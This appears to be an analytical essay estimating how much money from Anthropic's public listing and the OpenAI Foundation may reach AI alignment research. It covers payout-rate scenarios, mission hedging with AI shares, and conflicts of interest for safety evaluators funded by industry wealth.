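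The OpenAI Foundation gave away about $41 million in 2025. It has since approved $1 billion of grants in eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by The New York Times. The foundation has promised $25 billion for curing diseases and "AI resilience", its name for reducing AI's risks to society. It has set no deadline and has not said how it will split the money between the two. At the recent pace of about $1.5 billion a year, giving away $25 billion would take almost 17 years, even if every grant counted towards the promise.

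### From shares to grants

A lock-up is an agreement that stops insiders from selling shares for some months after a company lists, since heavy selling would push the price down. For most of Anthropic's staff, it lasts up to 180 days, until mid-May 2027, but could end sooner once the company reports its first-quarter results. The cofounders' lock-up lasts up to a year, though they can sell part of their holdings after about 180 days. Some employees already have cash to give, because Anthropic let current and former staff sell up to $6 billion of shares in February 2026.

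Even after the lock-ups end, the owners could not sell all their shares at $83 each. Anthropic's three pools hold about 3 billion shares, three times as many as the company sold in its record offering. Selling them over ten years would be manageable, but selling them all in one year would probably raise much less than the $249 billion they are worth at that price.

Many employees will give through donor-advised funds, which are accounts at charities. The donor puts in shares, takes the tax deduction at once and recommends grants later. The donor can't take the shares back, so a revocable promise becomes a permanent gift. But American law sets no deadline for granting the money, whereas a private foundation has to pay out about 5% of its assets each year. A limited liability company such as Anthropic's fund has no minimum payout either.

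Adam Nash runs Daffy, one of the firms that provide these accounts to Anthropic's staff. He told the Associated Press that he expects people in AI to give faster than earlier donors because they can already see AI's effects (*Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, AsiaOne, 2026). Nash has an interest in saying so, but he may be right, because someone who thinks the next five years are the most important for alignment has little reason to leave money in an account for 20.

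The expected money is already affecting other donors. Jeff Kaufman, who leads a project to detect new pathogens, reasoned in late 2025 that if a lot of money would soon reach the causes he supports, a dollar given before then would do more good than one given after, and he planned his own giving accordingly. This effect is useful if it leads donors to give sooner, but a group that hires because of those early donations will struggle to pay its staff if the larger sums come late.

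### What the owners want to pay for

Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) suggests that the company's fund could be used for large donations to nonprofits, payments to particular groups of people and help for workers who lose out to AI. Anthropic has not suggested using the fund for alignment research. The company keeps its safety research in-house because that work has "both a public benefit component and for-profit value".

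That reason applies only to research with some for-profit value. Delaney and colleagues found that several kinds of alignment research, such as safety by design, have hardly any. By Anthropic's own logic, a charitable fund should pay for this research. The company's board might come to agree. A trust elects most of the board's members, and Anthropic intends the trustees to have no financial stake in the company and to include experts in AI safety.

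The company's other recent commitments give little sign of such a plan:

| Anthropic's commitment | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Labour market programme | $200M | Studying and easing AI's effects on workers |
| Claude Corps | $150M | Placing early-career workers at nonprofits to help them use AI |
| San Francisco Foundation | $50M | Bay Area nonprofits, starting with a food bank and a winter shelter |
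| Public First Action | $40M | Campaigning for AI safeguards |

None of this $440 million is for alignment research, although Anthropic also pays for its fellowship and its own laboratories. The cofounders' interests seem similarly broad. In an essay on AI's risks, Amodei discussed his pledge and argued that people who get rich from the technology should deal with its economic consequences, above all extreme concentration of wealth. According to the US Treasury secretary, at least one cofounder will soon donate to a savings programme for American children.

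Employees are the most likely source of alignment money. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, has written that many of his colleagues are "socially integrated into the AI safety community" and could become major donors to its nonprofits. Nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for one effective altruism conference in San Francisco in early 2026. But effective altruists also care about malaria and farm animals, so staff who give through the movement's advisers may end up mostly funding malaria nets. Other employees prefer to give to politics, and by March Anthropic staff had given about $400,000 to four candidates who favour AI regulation.

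The OpenAI Foundation names alignment as a purpose. Taylor's *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* lists independent testing, stronger industry standards and foundational safety research among the things the foundation will support. Wojciech Zaremba, the OpenAI co-founder who runs the resilience programme, is more guarded. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, he recalls that OpenAI's early team thought a good outcome depended mainly on solving alignment, which he now considers "only one part of the puzzle". He still wants more alignment science outside the companies.

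The foundation was finalising at least $130 million in resilience grants, but Zaremba did not name the recipients. An even split among the programme's four areas would give model safety about $33 million, some of it for testing and standards. Estimates of AI safety funding in 2026 include $130 million to $250 million from the foundation, which is probably several times what it gives to alignment.

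Much of the foundation's other money goes to health and community work. It began its life sciences programme with $100 million in April. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) announced more than $125 million for scientific datasets, and *Supporting Communities* (OpenAI Foundation, 2026) lists 163 local nonprofits that will share $50 million. These may be excellent grants, but they show that a foundation can come from an AI company and still spend most of its money on work other than AI safety.

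### Will the money arrive?

In May 2026 Nan Ransohoff, who works on public goods at the payments company Stripe, estimated that the value of leading American AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year to philanthropy. That is 6% of the $617 billion that Americans gave to charity in 2025. About 2% of the $37 billion would match what donors are likely to give to technical AI safety in 2026.

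Ransohoff's figure is for intended giving, and the main objections are that donors may give late, give less than they intend, or not give at all. Kumar Garg, whose nonprofit Renaissance Philanthropy matches donors with scientific projects, told the Associated Press that spending charitable money is hard and doesn't follow automatically from having it. The historian Benjamin Soskis says few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". David Callahan, the editor of Inside Philanthropy, has noticed that very rich people often give modestly or not at all in the early years, partly because they are busy.

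The philosopher Émile Torres, a critic of effective altruism, adds that people's values change. A cofounder who makes a sincere pledge at 40 may want something else at 50. The risk is greater if the pledge is revocable and the sum has since tripled.

There are reasons to expect AI donors to do better than earlier ones. Soskis thinks the sense of extreme danger and promise around AI should make them give sooner. Callahan points out that Facebook's founders, including Moskovitz, set up their charities around the time the company went public, which made early giving more normal. He expects Anthropic's cofounders to follow through eventually because he sees little else to do with so much money, and he questions whether they would leave $14 billion to a child.

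The match also gives employees a reason to pledge, since doing so can multiply their gift by four. Giving $37 billion a year would take about 9% of the four pools, which is fast but not absurd for people who want to give within their lifetimes. But that figure looks too high for the next two or three years, because Anthropic's fund has no timetable, the OpenAI Foundation gives away less than 1% of its assets a year, and the cofounders remain under lock-up for most of 2027. Even $5 billion in 2027 would be a lot for charities to receive from donors who have mostly never run a grant programme.

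### A stress test

The yearly sum for alignment depends on three things:

alignment funding = value of the shares × share of them paid out each year × share of gifts that goes to alignment

The table applies this to the whole $415 billion. The figures in brackets show what happens if both companies' shares lose half their value and donors keep giving away the same percentage.

| Paid out each year | 1% to alignment | 5% to alignment | 20% to alignment |
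|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $42M ($21M) | $208M ($104M) | $830M ($415M) |
| 5% | $208M ($104M) | $1.0B ($520M) | $4.2B ($2.1B) |
| 10% | $415M ($208M) | $2.1B ($1.0B) | $8.3B ($4.2B) |

If both companies' shares instead rose by 50%, every amount would be 50% larger, or slightly more if Anthropic's board also added shares to its fund.

The right-hand column shows the result if everyone gave like Coefficient Giving, which spends roughly a fifth of its money on technical AI safety. That seems unlikely given what the owners have said. At the other extreme, 1% would be very little for people who made their fortunes at a company that describes itself as focused on safety.

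The results range from $21 million to $8.3 billion, and the share price explains little of the difference. A fall by half in the share price matters much less than the payout rate, which can change the result tenfold, or the alignment share, which can change it twentyfold. A laboratory's funding therefore depends more on what a few thousand people decide to support than on how the market performs.

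Treating the pools separately gives a more realistic picture. The payout rates and alignment shares below are guesses, except that the OpenAI Foundation's are based on its grants so far and an even split of its resilience programme:

| Pool | Paid out each year | Share to alignment | At $83 | After a fall of half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | 2% | 1% | $14M | $7M |
| Employees and match | 10% | 10% | $660M | $330M |
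| Cofounders | 2% | 5% | $112M | $56M |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0.9% | 3% | $45M | $23M |
| **Total** | | | **$831M** | **$416M** |

On these guesses, the employees' pool is the smallest but provides about four-fifths of the money. Employees seem keener on alignment than the institutions, and they have fewer reasons to wait. If they gave only 2% of their shares a year instead of 10%, the total would fall to about $300 million, a larger drop than the crash causes.

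The last column is probably too pessimistic about the OpenAI Foundation. A foundation that pays out less than 1% of its assets a year can lose half of them and keep its grants unchanged for decades, if its board is willing. Employees who hope to give away 10% a year could not sustain their giving for nearly as long, and they may also have lost savings or their jobs in the same crash. They can protect their gifts by moving shares into a donor-advised fund as soon as the lock-up allows and having the fund sell them. An employee who did this before a crash could still pay a laboratory in full after it, without the risk of an FTX-style clawback.

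The shares can lose value in the meantime. In Anthropic's first days on the market, the price fell from about $95 early on November 19 to $87.64 at the close on November 23. The fall reduced the combined value of the fund, the employees' pledges and the match by $12 billion, at least 15 times what donors are likely to give to technical AI safety in all of 2026. A charity that budgets around a pledge of shares should assume a price much lower than the latest one.

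The highest amounts in the grid also depend on somebody being able to spend the money. Experienced grantmakers are already scarce, so most of the $8 billion a year for alignment would stay in donors' accounts unless researchers found ways to use far more compute.

### Do AI shares pay out when the need is greatest?

Standard investment advice would have all these donors sell quickly and diversify, but there is also an argument for keeping the shares. A charity that fights climate change could buy oil shares so that it has more money to respond with if oil companies thrive and the climate gets worse. The economist Brigitte Roth Tran calls this mission hedging. Similarly, AI shares should rise when AI advances quickly, which is also when alignment research is most urgent.

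Take a fund with $100 million. AI shares will turn that into $160 million in a boom or $40 million in a slump, with equal chances, while a safe investment stays at $100 million. The average is the same. Suppose the need for alignment research is also high half the time, and that a dollar then does three units of good instead of one. Let *c* be the chance that the need is high during a boom, which makes the chance during a slump 1 − *c*. A dollar does 1 + 2*c* units of good on average in a boom and 3 − 2*c* in a slump. The good that the shares do, in millions of units, is therefore

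½ × 160 × (1 + 2c) + ½ × 40 × (3 − 2c) = 140 + 120c

The safe investment produces a benefit of 200 whatever the value of *c*. If booms and high need always coincide, the shares produce 260, which is 30% more for the same average amount of money. If booms and high need are unrelated, the shares have no advantage.

This assumes the hundredth million is as useful as the first. In practice, a field that suddenly gets 60% more money will spend some of it badly, and a 60% cut forces it to lay off good people. The last column below instead assumes that quadrupling a budget only doubles what it achieves.

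| Chance that need is high in a boom | Shares compared with the safe investment, every dollar equally useful | The same, with diminishing returns |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | +30% | +11% |
| 75% | +15% | +3% |
| 50% | 0% | −5% |
| 25% | −15% | −13% |

With diminishing returns to funding, holding the shares as a hedge is worthwhile only if the need is high in at least two out of three booms. The exact threshold depends on the invented numbers, but with any similar numbers, the link between share prices and danger must be fairly strong to make up for the uneven income.

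It is hard to imagine AI becoming extremely powerful over ten or 20 years without making somebody a lot of money, but AI progress and financial returns could easily diverge over two or three years. Today's models would still exist after a crash. High interest rates could sink the shares of companies that had borrowed heavily to buy chips, even as their researchers kept making progress. A price war could make AI cheaper and more widely used but also less profitable.

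Donors who hold AI shares as a hedge would do worst after an accident. If a company's model did serious harm, its shares would probably fall because of lawsuits, new laws and lost customers. The accident would also show that alignment research was further behind than people had thought, so donors would have less money just when more people agreed that they should give more.

A crash in AI share prices would give alignment researchers more time, since companies that can't raise money train fewer large models and progress slows. But it would probably also reduce safety spending inside the companies, and laboratories would still have to pay salaries in the meantime. Donors therefore can't count on a crash to reduce the need for their money.

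Timing is also a problem because research takes years and, in Gan's model, does more good early. A fund that grows until AI is obviously dangerous will have a lot of money, but much of the research it could pay for will come too late. Mission hedging therefore works better for things money can buy quickly, such as compute for automated researchers, than for training people.

Shares in a single company are a poor hedge. On November 23 the Nasdaq index rose by about 6% after Nvidia reinstated its chief executive, but Anthropic's shares fell. They could fall much further if another company built the most dangerous model. A donor who takes the hedging argument seriously would swap most of their Anthropic shares for a mix of AI companies and chipmakers, and keep enough in safe assets to cover the grants promised for the next few years. Employees and cofounders mostly hold one company's shares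 because that is how they were paid, so any hedge they have is largely accidental.

### Money from the companies under study

Hedging also gives a funder a financial interest in AI companies doing well, which may affect what it is willing to fund. Research that finds a serious flaw in Claude could reduce the value of every pool of Anthropic shares. The cofounders would still have this conflict if they kept their 80% pledges, because the remaining 20% of their shares would be worth about $28 billion at the offer price.

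Nonprofits have responded in very different ways:

| Organisation | Policy on AI company money, as Transformer reported it in March 2026 |
|---|---|
| METR, which evaluates models | Refuses money from AI companies, their executives and people it works with on major risk decisions |
| Tarbell, which supports journalism | Refuses money from frontier companies and from their employees |
| Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress | Accepts money from large AI companies |
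| Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute | No published policy on gifts from frontier companies' staff |

METR told Transformer that it has usually been stricter than its policy requires and has turned down donations to protect both its impartiality and its reputation for impartiality. The policy's wording would allow a gift from an ordinary engineer at Anthropic. It also leaves unclear whether a foundation that controls an AI company counts as an AI company itself. That will matter if the OpenAI Foundation starts paying for independent tests of AI models, because the foundation's wealth depends on how well OpenAI's models do.

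Indirect gifts are harder to refuse. An employee can put money into a fund at Coefficient Giving, which can then support the group that evaluates the employee's company. A donor-advised fund can make a grant without naming the donor. The personal ties are also close. Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, and Moskovitz was an early investor in the company. Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic shares into a nonprofit in 2025 so as not to profit from them personally, but a charity that holds the shares can still gain or lose money as Anthropic's value changes.

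Anthropic's safety policy, updated in February 2026, calls for outside reviewers with no financial interest in the company. Karnofsky, who led the update, acknowledged that the company's staff could be a major source of money for the nonprofits best placed to do the reviews. A nonprofit can sell donated shares on the day it gets them, but next year's gift still depends on the share price and on the goodwill of people whose work it is judging.

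Critics expect the bias to appear mainly in which work goes unfunded. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, quoted in Transformer, predicted that donors from the industry would be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them". The groups most likely to lose out are those that want AI development to stop or slow down, such as PauseAI. Holly Elmore, who runs its American branch, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund it to serve Anthropic's interests. That is hard to prove, since a funder who thinks protest doesn't work might also turn PauseAI down. The forum commenter also warned that any group taking the money would be easy to portray as a lobbying arm for Anthropic's shareholders.

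A broader objection is that AI companies should not decide what counts as doing good. DeVaan, who has studied the giving of the very rich, told Fortune (2026) that "the fox can't guard the henhouse," arguing that the public should define the companies' duties and that governments should do their own research on AI's harms. This is a good argument for public funding of evaluations, but a less convincing reason to refuse private money, because governments outside Britain spend little on alignment and turning down a gift would not make them spend more.

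Supporters of funding from AI wealth can reply that the donors know the subject. Leif Wenar, a Stanford philosopher and severe critic of effective altruism, would be "very enthusiastic" about Anthropic's employees spending their wealth on improving their own industry, where they are the experts. He also trusts most of them to honour their pledges. But he thinks that paying people to hold you accountable is always risky, and that good intentions won't survive competition without rules for the whole industry.

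Karnofsky defends working with companies on practical grounds, favouring getting them to do more and more things that reduce risk without slowing them down. Many alignment researchers would agree that this is useful, and a method that companies adopt does more good than one they ignore. But one would also expect this position from someone with a stake in a company's growth, and it leaves out research that might conclude that the company should slow down. Resolution's founders stayed outside the companies partly so that they could state such conclusions.

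If 2,500 or so employees each choose where to give, some may fund critics of their employer, as independent-minded people in most industries do. The benefit of having many donors disappears if they all let the same few advisers choose for them. Coefficient Giving has asked new donors to correct its blind spots, which would be hard to do if they let it decide where their money goes.

Most of the money has not been given out yet, so the critics are making a forecast. By 2028 people should be able to test it by checking whether any of the new money went to groups that have published damaging findings about Anthropic or OpenAI, or campaigned for limits on them. Donor-advised funds will make the grants harder to trace, so employees who want people to trust their giving could publish theirs.

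The conflict of interest matters much less when other people can check the research. If an Anthropic employee pays a mathematician to prove a theorem about debate between AI systems, anyone can check the proof, so it makes no difference who paid. But an evaluator's report on whether a model is safe to release involves private data and a lot of judgement, so readers have to trust the evaluator.

In November 2026 OpenAI began letting METR, Apollo Research and two other groups assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on disclosing conflicts of interest and on cooling-off periods, and a process for settling disputes. The rules are sensible, but an assessor that wants to be invited back still has a reason to soften its criticism.

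Evaluators have good reason to refuse money from AI companies and their leaders, but most alignment theorists can safely take it. Evaluators and the industry's critics would then get little from the fastest-growing source of funds. Donors with no AI shares could do the most good by funding those groups first and letting Anthropic's employees fund alignment theory.
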